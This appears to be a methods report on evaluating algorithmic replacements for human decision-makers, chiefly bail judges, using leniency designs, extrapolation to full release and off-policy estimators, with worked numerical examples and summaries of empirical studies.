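Chen and colleagues call contraction a heuristic and work out when data from several decision-makers determine the answer exactly. With two judges, their formula divides the lenient judge's extra missed dates by that judge's extra releases, 42/200, and applies the resulting 21% to everyone. This is correct only if, among people with the same recorded features, those whose release depends on the judge are on average as risky as everyone else. Judges who jail the riskiest people first would usually violate that condition. In the example, a 21% rate means that releasing all 1,000 defendants would lead to 210 missed dates. The lenient judge's releases account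 for 126 of them, so 84 of the 100 people that judge jailed would have to miss court, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong.

### Extrapolating to full release

Another approach is to estimate what would happen if the court released everyone in a group. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) illustrate this with a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly every defendant. If that judge's cases were randomly assigned, the misconduct rate among the people released would be close to the average for all defendants. Real courts rarely have such a judge, so Arnold and colleagues estimate how the misconduct rate changes from stricter to more lenient judges and extrapolate to a release rate of 100%.

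They used this average to compare how often New York judges release Black and white defendants who would behave the same way, but the same calculation can evaluate an AI. If an AI released everyone whose risk score fell below some cut-off, its misconduct rate would be the average for all defendants below that cut-off, including those whom judges jailed.

Suppose three judges release 60%, 75% and 90% of the defendants below the cut-off, and 12%, 14% and 16% of the people they release commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 15-point increase in the release rate. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives a misconduct rate of 16 + 10 × (2/15), or about 17.3%.

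| Released, of those below the cut-off | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 defendants | Misconduct per 100 extra releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 7.2 | – |
| 75% | 14% | 10.5 | 22 |
| 90% | 16% | 14.4 | 26 |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 17.3% | 17.3 | 29 |

The last column shows what the straight line implies about the people whom even the most lenient judge jailed. Each step towards leniency adds somewhat riskier people, and using the line means assuming that risk keeps rising at about the same pace, so that 29% of the final tenth would commit misconduct. But the most lenient judge may have jailed those people for an unusually strong reason, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If 60% of them would have committed misconduct, the rate at full release would be 20.4% instead of 17.3%. This matters less when the most lenient judge releases nearly everyone.

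A straight line can also underestimate the misconduct rate at full release if lenient judges are better than strict ones at predicting misconduct. Their skill would keep misconduct low among the people they release, so the line would stay flat as it approached full release, even though skill can't lower the rate once everyone is released.

Judges' skill may vary in other ways without invalidating the calculation. Arnold and colleagues need the average relationship between leniency and misconduct to hold beyond the most lenient judges in the data. They do not need to model how judges decide or make the common assumption of monotonicity, under which a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter one would.

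### Whom New York's stricter judges jailed

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency to compare judges with a machine-learning algorithm in New York City. Their data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 who received a pretrial release decision. In the New York results, "crime" means failure to appear in court, because state law requires bail judges there to consider only the risk of flight. The judges also received a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the algorithm is compared with people who had a simple tool.

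Each case went to a judge who was working at the time. The researchers grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and compared judges only within the same group. They used the 577 groups with at least five judges, which contained 56.5% of the cases, and divided the judges in each group into fifths by leniency.

If judges and the algorithm agreed about risk, a slightly stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge released. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth, and could have drawn all of these extra detentions from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. Only 33.2% came from that group, and the rest were people the algorithm rated as less risky.

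The judges may have known something about the apparently safe people they jailed, so this pattern alone does not prove they were wrong. Missed court dates provide a better test. Compared with the most lenient fifth, the stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed dates. Jailing the same number of additional people, chosen by the algorithm from those the lenient judges released, would have reduced missed dates by 32.9%. Any benefit from the stricter judges' private information is already included in the 18.7%.

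The simulation starts from people the lenient judges chose to release, so the gap could still reflect those judges' unusual skill at screening out dangerous defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence against this possibility.

### From stricter detention to a full handover

The ranking test covers only jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released. A court that delegated its decisions would also release some of the people its judges had jailed. To simulate this, Kleinberg and colleagues re-ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released the safest, keeping the overall release rate the same. They had to impute outcomes for the jailed people whom the algorithm would release, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records.

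In the simulation, missed court dates fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could have jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing the rate of missed dates.

| New York result | People jailed | Missed court dates | What the result rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges' actual choices | 13.0 points more | 18.7% fewer | Random assignment |
| Same number jailed in the algorithm's order | 13.0 points more | 32.9% fewer | Random assignment |
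| Same reduction in missed dates, in the algorithm's order | 6.3 points more | 18.7% fewer | Random assignment |
| All defendants re-ranked, same release rate | No change | 24.7% fewer | Imputed outcomes |
| All defendants re-ranked, same rate of missed dates | About 42% fewer | No change | Imputed outcomes |

*The first three rows compare results with those of the most lenient fifth of judges, and the last two with those of all judges.*

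The re-ranking results come closest to describing a handover to AI, but the evidence for them is weaker because imputation ignores any private information the judges had. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* needs a similar assumption to get an exact answer, and it also requires that every kind of person has some chance of release.

New York judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court, which makes about 112 missed dates per thousand defendants. A 24.7% fall would mean about 28 fewer. Suppose that, for every thousand defendants, the algorithm would release 150 whom the judges had jailed. The imputed outcomes would be wrong enough to erase the gain if those 150 missed court about 18 percentage points more often than similar-looking people whom judges released. So a modest amount of private information would reduce the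 benefit, but it would take a lot to reverse the result.

Kleinberg and colleagues report that their findings stayed qualitatively similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about unrecorded factors. They also repeated the exercise with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, counting rearrests as well as missed court dates. The simulated reduction in these outcomes was 18.8% at an unchanged release rate. In New York, the gains from their algorithm were 25% larger than those from logistic regression, so this older statistical method achieved most of the benefit.

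None of these figures measures what happened when a court adopted an algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the evidence shows that AI decision aids have had little or no effect on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is consistent with the New York simulation, which assumes that the court follows the algorithm's ranking in every case, but it makes the 24.7% figure a poor forecast for a tool that only advises judges.

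### Comparing each judge at the same release rate

To separate judges' skill at predicting misconduct from their leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. For judge j, they calculated

effect of discretion = M(j) − M(algorithm at j's release rate),

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested for a new offence. A positive number means that the judge's choices lead to more misconduct than the algorithm's. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but was stricter, would score zero.

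The judge's own misconduct rate, M(j), is recorded. The researchers estimated the algorithm's rate by extrapolating to the case where every defendant below a risk cut-off is released. If 80% of all defendants in the earlier example fall below the cut-off, then 17.3% is the algorithm's misconduct rate when it releases 80% of defendants. If a judge who also releases 80% has a misconduct rate of 19%, that judge's discretion adds 1.7 percentage points. The researchers repeated the extrapolation at cut-offs that covered the whole range of judges' release rates.

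The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. They went against the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases, jailing 12% of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have jailed.

This comparison produced the 2.4-point average rise in misconduct (standard error 0.5) and the finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The 2.4-point figure comes from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* article repeats the split between 90% and 10%.

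The working paper also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than chance. Defendants released by coin toss would, on average, have the misconduct rate of the whole population, which the extrapolation puts at 14.7%. The 69% figure is much less certain than the estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Its standard error is 14.1 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6.1 points, which leaves little doubt that most judges did worse than the algorithm if the method's assumptions hold.

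Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have had a lower misconduct rate among released defendants by releasing everyone. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to nearly 15 in every 100 defendants.

The 14.7% figure also depends on how the researchers extrapolate. It fell to 13.5% when they used a method that gives more weight to the most lenient judges. One reason to trust the extrapolation is that the more skilled judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so the lenient judges do not seem to have been systematically better at predicting misconduct.

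### Testing other explanations

The judges may look worse than the algorithm because the extrapolation is wrong or because they were pursuing other goals. Angelova and colleagues tested several such explanations by changing the analysis and recounting how many judges did worse.

| Possible explanation | Change to the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | – | 90% |
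| The line goes wrong beyond the most lenient judge | Extrapolate only as far as that judge, then allow for the best and worst cases | At least 87% |
| Judges care most about serious offences | Weight each offence by its cost to society | 91% |
| Judges treat some groups more leniently on purpose | Repeat the analysis by race, age, education and severity of charge | At least 74% in every group |
| The correction for chance variation is wrong | Use a different statistical correction | 92% |

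The first test is reassuring because it hardly relies on straight-line extrapolation to people whom every judge jailed. At low risk scores, usually at least one judge released every defendant. An analysis that ignored the random assignment and allowed for every possible outcome among jailed defendants could only place the share of underperforming judges between 0% and 98%.

The judges might also have accepted more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally. About a third had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants who would behave the same way. But the judges who did better on fairness also tended to do better on accuracy, so this trade-off is unlikely to explain the poor results of the rest.

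These tests cannot rule out every other goal a judge might have. For example, a judge who tends to release parents of young children could do so within every racial and age group. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so by that standard the resulting misconduct counts against the judge. An evaluator who thinks parenthood should matter would reach a different conclusion from the same data.

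The judges look slightly worse when compared with a better algorithm. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest and number of previous convictions. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning algorithm like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used, misconduct fell by a further 0.4 percentage points and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

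### The judges who did better

If the best judges were just lucky, a court would lose nothing by replacing them along with the others. Angelova and colleagues tested for luck by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second, so some of the difference between judges is lasting skill.

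This suggests that a court could do better by delegating only some judges' cases. The researchers separated the judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm from the rest. Discretion raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 1.5 points among the other judges. Letting the AI override those other judges would do harm on average, at least on this measure. But the court would have trouble deciding whom to exempt, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

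The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference in their performance probably comes from how they used information the algorithm lacked. The better judges outperformed a model trained to predict their own decisions, while the others did worse than their model. This qualifies the New York finding that a predicted judge beats the real one, because that finding was an average across judges.

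The weaker judges' errors appear to come partly from overreacting to bad news. After a weaker judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not change detectably after such cases.

Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they attached to release rather than from better predictions. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If these conditions prevent misconduct, the judges' results reflect both whom they released and the conditions they imposed. An AI that only chose between release and jail would lose that benefit, even if it ranked defendants as well as the judges did.

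The results also come from a court where judges had little chance to learn anything beyond what was in the file. They generally decided before the hearing, using a written report that contained the algorithm's scores. Defendants then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and judges typically asked them nothing. In a court where judges question defendants and hear from both sides before deciding, their private information might improve their decisions more, and the same algorithm could compare less favourably with them.

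## Checking a leniency design before relying on it

The results from New York and the mid-Atlantic city depend on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. For instance, a clerk may steer difficult cases to certain judges, or lenient judges may also supervise defendants more closely. Economists have plenty of practice checking for such failures. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025), a guide for researchers, counts at least 136 studies that use leniency designs, on subjects including bail, foster care and patents.

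### The effect as a ratio

The standard version of the design uses the decision-maker as an instrumental variable and expresses the result as a ratio. With two decision-makers,

effect of the decision = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in how often they make the decision.

In the earlier example, one judge releases 90% of defendants and has 12.6 missed court dates per 100 cases, while the other releases 70% and has 8.4. The effect of release is therefore (12.6 − 8.4) ÷ (90 − 70) = 0.21, or 21 missed dates for every 100 people whose release depends on which judge they get. Economists call these people compliers, and their cases are the marginal ones.

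Someone in jail cannot miss a court date, so in this example the effect of release equals the missing outcome, the chance that these people would have missed court if released. Other outcomes, such as conviction, can occur whether or not the judge jails the defendant before trial. For conviction, the ratio measures how much release changes the chance of being convicted.

### Comparing people who could have received the same case

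Few organisations assign cases by lottery, but many assign them almost randomly within some part of their work. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) uses the US patent office as an example. The office sends each application to a group of specialist examiners, and the choice of examiner within the group is effectively random. Many groups assign applications by the last digit of the serial number. An analyst should therefore compare examiners only within the same group and year, to avoid mistaking differences between technologies for differences between examiners.

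Leaving out a control of this kind can badly bias the estimate. Suppose the strict judge works at weekends, when defendants are riskier, and this adds 2 missed dates per 100 cases, raising the judge's figure from 8.4 to 10.4. The estimated effect then falls from 21% to 11%, and an evaluator would think releasing marginal defendants was about half as risky as it really is.

The usual test checks whether lenient and strict decision-makers receive similar cases, based on facts recorded before assignment. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested eight such facts about 32,514 first-time patent applications from startups, including how much venture capital the firm had raised. Seven showed no statistically significant link to the examiner's leniency at the 5% level, and the eighth showed only a small one. This test can't detect sorting on something nobody recorded, such as a clerk's impression that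 a defendant will be trouble, so an evaluator also needs to find out how the office actually assigns cases and whether staff can swap them.

### What else the decision-maker does

The exclusion condition requires that the decision-maker affect the outcome only through the decision under study. Chyn and colleagues give the example of a bail judge who also decides whether a defendant gets a public defender. If lenient judges appoint more defenders, their defendants may do better in court because of the lawyer, and the formula would count the improvement as an effect of release.

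Supervision could distort a human baseline in the same way. Suppose the lenient judge orders supervision for many of those released, and this prevents 14 missed court dates. The judge's total falls from 126 to 112, and the estimated effect of release falls to (112 − 84) ÷ 200 = 14%. If an AI released the same marginal defendants without supervision, 21% of them would miss court.

Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, show that the design can still work even if judges affect outcomes in other ways, as long as these effects are, on average, unrelated to how lenient the judges are. If the court records judges' other decisions, such as ordering supervision, an evaluator can check whether lenient judges make them more often. But if every judge orders supervision equally often, the design measures the effect of release with supervision, which is still the wrong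 figure for an AI that cannot order it.

### Whether people rank cases in the same order

The conditions so far would be enough if everyone responded to a decision in the same way. But some defendants are riskier than others, so the result also depends on which defendants each judge releases. The standard design therefore assumes monotonicity, which in effect means that all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff for release.

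Suppose instead that the strict judge would release 50 people whom the lenient judge would jail, while the lenient judge would release 250 whom the strict judge would jail. The lenient judge still releases 200 more people overall. If 20% of the 250 would miss court (50 people) and 60% of the 50 would (30 people), the lenient judge has only 20 more missed court dates. The formula gives 20 ÷ 200 = 10%, half the lower of the two true rates.

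People may rank cases differently because they have different priorities. Patent examiners, for example, have to consider usefulness, novelty and non-obviousness, and there is no reason to expect them all to weigh these the same way.

With three or more decision-makers, the design can still be valid if some cases depart from the overall order of leniency. Frandsen and colleagues' weaker condition, average monotonicity, requires that for each case the people who would grant it be at least as lenient, on average, as those who would refuse it. Suppose three judges with equal caseloads release 60%, 80% and 90% of defendants. A defendant whom only the 80% judge would release violates strict monotonicity, because the 90% judge would refuse despite being more lenient. The average condition still holds, because the other two judges' average release rate is 75%, which is below 80%. It would fail for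 a defendant whom only the 60% judge would release.

Direct evidence on strict monotonicity is scarce because two judges rarely decide the same case. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study by Sigstad (2026) of courts where judges sit in panels. The judges often violated strict monotonicity, but not badly enough to bias the estimates much.

### Tests of the ranking assumption

When each case has only one decision-maker, an evaluator can still look for patterns that a shared ranking would rule out. Frandsen and colleagues' test compares judges who have similar release rates. If two judges rank defendants the same way and release the same share, they release the same kinds of people, so their outcomes should differ only by chance. If their release rates differ by 5 percentage points, their rates of missed court dates can differ by at most 5 points.

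Chyn and colleagues applied this test to 91,282 bail cases from Miami-Dade County, Florida, with conviction as the outcome. The data failed the test at the 1% level because conviction rates differed among judges with similar release rates by more than chance would explain. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that detects more violations. In court data from Stevenson (2018), this newer test rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

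A failed test does not show whether exclusion or monotonicity is violated, and the weaker average conditions may still hold. To check average monotonicity, analysts usually test whether judges who are lenient overall also release more people within each recorded group, such as people with a previous offence. In Miami, Chyn and colleagues found a positive relationship in every group they examined, although it was too weak to distinguish from zero for violent charges, and they went on to use the design.

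The ratio formula provides another check. Suppose the lenient judge releases 400 people who face felony charges and the strict judge releases 340. Then 60 of the 200 extra releases, or 30%, are felony cases. If the strict judge had released 410 such people, the share would be −5%, which is impossible and would suggest that the judges rank defendants differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a version of this check for many decision-makers, but they expect it to catch only gross violations.

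### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Differences in skill also break strict monotonicity, because less skilled people rank some cases in the wrong order. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found an example among 3,199 radiologists who read chest X-rays for emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. An X-ray usually went to whoever was on call. The researchers examined about 4.7 million cases and counted pneumonia as missed if a patient left without the diagnosis and received it within ten days.

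If all radiologists ranked X-rays in the same order, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss less of it. Each extra diagnosis could prevent at most one missed case and could not cause one, so the effect of a diagnosis on missed cases would lie between −1 and 0. In the data, the estimated effect was positive, because the radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more.

For example, suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. The more skilled one diagnoses 80 people and misses 5 cases, while the less skilled one diagnoses 110 and misses 15. The formula gives (15 − 5) ÷ (110 − 80) = 0.33, as if every three extra diagnoses caused one missed case. Chan and colleagues point out that in this setting a standard leniency design would lead to the nonsensical conclusion that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come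 back with it.

The less skilled radiologists may have been acting sensibly. Chan and colleagues estimate from their model that radiologists regard a missed case as, on average, 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A radiologist who has trouble telling patients with the condition from those without it should then diagnose more people to be safe. Diagnosis rates therefore depend on skill, so even average monotonicity fails. In the model, differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

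The same data passed the usual check within recorded groups, because radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia overall also diagnosed more in each type of patient. That check could not show which radiologists were better at recognising pneumonia, so an evaluator should test the errors themselves whenever possible. In bail, one more release can add at most one missed court date and cannot remove any, so the estimated effect must lie between 0 and 1. The estimate of 0.21 passes this test, but this does not prove that the judges rank defendants the same way.

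Extrapolating to full release doesn't require monotonicity, because the order in which judges would release people no longer matters once everyone is released. But a link between skill and leniency like the one among radiologists could still distort the extrapolation.

### Many decision-makers with few cases each

The formula divides by the difference in release rates, so a small difference magnifies any error. If chance changes the gap in missed dates by half a percentage point, the estimated effect changes by 2.5 points when the judges' release rates are 20 points apart, and by 25 points when they are 2 points apart.

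Having few cases per decision-maker also causes bias. With many decision-makers, analysts often use two-stage least squares, which estimates each person's leniency from the data and then relates outcomes to it. If a loan officer has decided only ten applications, approving one raises the officer's measured approval rate by ten percentage points. An applicant with an unusually strong file therefore makes the officer look lenient, and the applicant's later success looks like a result of that leniency. This brings back some of the bias the design was meant to remove.

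Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much:

bias of two-stage least squares ≈ bias of a simple comparison ÷ expected first-stage F statistic.

The F statistic measures how much decision rates vary between officers relative to the variation expected from chance alone, so a value near 1 means the officers are hardly distinguishable. If officers approve half of all applications on average, and their true approval rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the expected F statistic is roughly 1 plus the number of cases per officer divided by 100.

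| Cases per officer | Expected F statistic | Share of the simple comparison's bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 100 | 2 | 50% |
| 900 | 10 | 10% |

Adding more officers with 20 cases each would not help, because the bias depends on the number of cases per officer.

The remedy is to measure an officer's leniency without using the case in question. Leaving the case out of only the officer's own average can still produce bias when the analysis has many controls. The adjustment for an office or year still uses an average that includes the case, which usually biases the result in the opposite direction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend UJIVE, the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator. It measures each officer's leniency relative to colleagues who could have received the same case, and leaves the case out of that estimate.

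The choice of method changed the results in the patent data. In a simple comparison, startups whose first application succeeded were 23.4 percentage points more likely to apply for another patent. The estimated effect of approval was 23.2 points with two-stage least squares, the older method, and 17.3 points with UJIVE. The standard errors were 1.6 and 5.5, respectively. Two-stage least squares therefore gave nearly the same estimate as the simple comparison, and its standard error made that estimate look far more precise than it was.

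If decision-makers receive cases in batches, the analyst has to leave out a case's whole batch when estimating leniency for that case. Miami's weekend bail judges each took every case in a shift, and defendants arrested on the same day may have had a lot in common. UJIVE with one defendant left out at a time suggested that release lowered the chance of conviction by 29.3 percentage points. Leaving out whole shifts raised the estimate to 43.1 points, but even with more than 90,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 to 83 points, too wide to show whether the effect was small or very large.

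Chyn and colleagues advise against the common rule of discarding a design if its F statistic is below 10. In their simulations, when judges differed very little, the confidence intervals of results that passed the rule excluded the true effect about half the time. They suggest checking only that a judge's leniency in other cases predicts more releases in the present one.

### Cases on which all the judges agree

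Even a design that passes every test estimates effects only for marginal cases, because defendants whom every judge would release, or every judge would jail, contribute nothing to the differences between judges. In Miami, Chyn and colleagues estimate that 28% of marginal defendants faced a felony charge, compared with 52% of all defendants, and that 5% faced a violent charge, compared with 21%. The Miami estimate therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if an AI released people accused of violence.

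In the earlier example of a thousand bail cases, the AI would release 90 people whom judges jailed. Suppose some judges in the court would have released 50 of them, but none would have released the other 40. If the design shows that 10 of the 50 would have missed court, the total for all 90 could be anything from 10 to 50. The AI matches the judges on missed dates if the total is 15, so the verdict depends on whether more than five of the 40 would have missed court, which the judges' disagreements can't show.

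This matters because a court might adopt an AI to correct mistakes that all its judges make. If every judge overestimates the danger from some kind of defendant, none of them releases such people, and the AI's most valuable overrides are among the cases the design cannot assess. Its most harmful overrides could also be among those cases, if every judge jails certain people for a good reason that is missing from the file.

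When the AI would jail people whom every judge releases, past records show which of them missed court. But for an outcome such as conviction, which can follow either decision, the evaluator would also need to know what would have happened if they had been jailed. Past records can't show this, because no judge jailed them.

An evaluator can estimate how many cases a leniency design cannot cover because every judge would jail the defendant. In each group of similar defendants, the share of such cases cannot exceed the share jailed by the most lenient judge. If that judge jails 2% of a low-risk group, the design covers nearly all of it, but if the judge jails 40% of another group, the design may provide no information about up to 40% of that group.

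Even within the design's reach, the marginal cases may differ from the cases where the AI would override the judge. The ratio averages over marginal cases, giving more weight to pairs of judges who differ a lot in leniency. An AI that picked out the safest marginal defendants would do better than this average suggests. Separate estimates for defendants with low and high AI risk scores would better reflect the cases the AI would change, but they would be less precise because each would use fewer cases.

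### A checklist

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' manual includes a five-step checklist for leniency designs in general. The version here adds a comparison with the AI's overrides.

| What to do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Find out how cases reach decision-makers, and compare only people who could have received the same case | Staff can swap cases or refer the hard ones to particular colleagues |
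| Compare facts recorded before assignment | Lenient people's cases look safer or riskier than strict people's |
| List the decision-maker's other powers, and check which of them the AI will have | Lenient people also order more supervision or legal help |
| Estimate the effect with UJIVE, leaving out whole batches if people receive cases that way | The confidence interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm |
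| Test whether people rank cases alike | People with equal decision rates have different outcomes, or an estimate falls outside its possible range |
| Compare the marginal cases with those the AI would decide differently | The AI would approve many cases of a kind that even the most lenient person refuses |

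## Estimating outcomes from logged decisions

Leniency designs need several people who decide similar cases differently. An organisation with one loan officer, or with no record of who decided each case, has to rely on the facts in its files instead. It can use off-policy evaluation, which takes data produced by one decision rule and estimates how another would perform. The first rule is called the logging policy and the second the target policy. When a court considers handing its bail decisions to an AI, the judges are the logging policy and the AI is the target policy.

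The evaluator looks for cases where judges happened to do what the AI would have done, then adjusts for how those cases differ from the rest. This works if the recorded data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome (unconfoundedness) and if, for each kind of case, judges sometimes make every decision the AI would make (overlap). Off-policy evaluation usually needs unconfoundedness, but a leniency design can do without it because cases are assigned to judges at random.

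### Three estimators

Suppose an AI would release every one of 1,000 defendants, half of whom have missed a court date before. The judges who heard their cases released some of them, with the following results.

| Missed court before? | Defendants | Released | Missed court this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 500 | 400 (80%) | 40 (10% of those released) |
| Yes | 500 | 100 (20%) | 30 (30% of those released) |

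Of the 500 people the judges released, 70 (14%) missed court. That figure is too low as an estimate of the AI's rate, because the judges released mostly people from the safer group.

**Outcome modelling** predicts what would have happened in every case. The analyst fits a model q(x, a) of the outcome when someone with recorded features x receives decision a, then averages its predictions for the AI's decisions, T(x):

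estimate = average of q(x, T(x)) over all cases.

In the example, the model predicts 10% for half the defendants and 30% for the other half, so the estimate is 20%. Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach to impute outcomes for jailed defendants in New York.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the model. If the analyst ignored previous missed dates and predicted 14% for everyone, the estimate would be 14%. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) points out that analysts cannot easily measure from the data how wrong such a model is.

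**Inverse-probability weighting** uses only outcomes that really happened, but counts some of them more than others. Judges released 20% of the people who had missed court before, so each person released from that group has to represent five people: one whom the judges released and four whom they jailed. The weight is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. In the safer group it is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. In general,

estimate = average of w × y over all cases,

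where y is the recorded outcome. The weight w is 1 ÷ L(a | x) if the recorded decision a matches the AI's, and 0 if it does not. L(a | x) is the chance that the logging policy makes decision a on such a case. Here the estimate is (1.25 × 40 + 5 × 30) ÷ 1,000, which is again 20%.

This method needs no model of outcomes, but it needs the right probabilities. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) argues that analysts usually understand the logging policy well. That is true of a website that chooses adverts with its own software. The judges' probabilities are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them with a model of human decisions such as h(x). An analyst who wrongly assumed that judges released half of each group would give everyone a weight of 2 and get an estimate of 14%.

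**The doubly robust estimator** starts with the predictions from outcome modelling and uses the weights to correct their errors:

estimate = average of q(x, T(x)) + w × (y − q(x, a)) over all cases.

The bad outcome model predicts 14% for everyone. That is 56 missed dates among the 400 people released from the safer group, 16 too many, and 14 among the 100 released from the riskier group, 16 too few. Weighting these errors gives a correction of 1.25 × (−16) + 5 × 16 = 60 missed dates per thousand defendants, which raises the estimate from 14% to 20%. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors in each group add up to zero, so the correction is zero even with the wrong weights.

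| What the analyst gets right | Outcome modelling | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the weights | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the outcome model | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Neither | 14% | 14% | 14% |

When decision-makers had private information, the last row usually applies. If judges jailed people because of something they heard in court, the outcome model and the weights both leave it out, and combining them doesn't help.

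### Large weights and small samples

A weight of 5 means that one person's behaviour counts five times, so chance matters more. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, 400 released defendants have a weight of 1.25 and 100 have a weight of 5. The effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 3,125 = 320, so the 500 defendants are about as informative as 320 equally weighted ones.

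That loss is modest, but it would be much larger if judges had released only 2% of the riskier group, or 10 people. Each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to 39. One more missed court date among them would raise the estimate by five percentage points.

If judges had released nobody in the riskier group, there would be no overlap and the weight would be 1 ÷ 0. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) explains that an evaluator cannot learn from the data what follows from a decision that the logging policy never took on that kind of case. Outcome modelling would still produce a number by extrapolating from other defendants, but the evaluator could not tell from the number alone that it was a guess.

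There is also a trade-off between unconfoundedness and overlap. Recording more about each case makes unconfoundedness more believable, because the judge has less information that isn't in the record. But it also makes the judge's decision easier to predict, and if the decision is fully predictable, there is no overlap.

### The Utah bail trial

Bail judges usually see the defendant and hear from lawyers, which makes unconfoundedness hard to defend. In four Utah counties, judges made the first decision about release online from a file, without seeing the defendant or hearing from lawyers. The file held the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and the results of any criminal-history search the judge chose to run. For *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) obtained the materials the judges had used.

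Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor risk tool, in a randomised trial in Wisconsin. The trial covered 9,855 cases, one for each defendant, and randomly assigned whether the judge saw the assessment. The researchers wanted to compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone.

When there are only two possible decisions, randomisation is enough to compare judges with and without the tool. Evaluating the tool alone takes more than randomisation, because the tool never decided a case. The researchers had to use cases in which the judge happened to agree with it.

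In this trial, "release" means release without cash bail. The tool recommended release for 66.0% of defendants whose judges did not see its advice. The judges released only about a fifth of that group, or 13.3% of all defendants, so the released defendants need an average weight of about 5. Judges and the tool disagreed in 57.7% of cases, nearly four times the share in the invented bail example.

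The raw results show why the evaluation has to adjust for what judges read. When the tool recommended release, 9.8% of defendants whom judges released were arrested for a new offence within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Judges may have correctly identified riskier defendants, or cash bail may have made people more likely to reoffend.

The officer's account was the most difficult part of the file to use, because it was free text. Imai and colleagues handled it in three steps:

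1. They had an open-source language model repeat each account word for word, and saved the numbers that the model computed internally as it did so.
2. They trained a second neural network to condense these numbers into a few features that help predict both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour.
3. They added those features to the other recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions, and used a doubly robust estimator.

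One purpose of the second step is to protect overlap. Imai and colleagues warn that using the raw text could make each judge's decision almost perfectly predictable.

Unconfoundedness is unusually plausible here because the judges had few ways to learn anything that the researchers could not read. It could still fail if the condensed features left out a relevant detail, or if a judge's own search found something that the other variables do not capture. These conditions also limit how far the trial's results apply to other courts, where judges who meet defendants may decide better or worse.

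Imai and colleagues score each system under many assumptions about how bad cash bail and new crimes are, including some in which a decision's utility depends on both potential outcomes. The scores change substantially with these assumptions. The worse cash bail is assumed to be, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges do better with the tool than without it, because judges without the tool impose cash bail more often.

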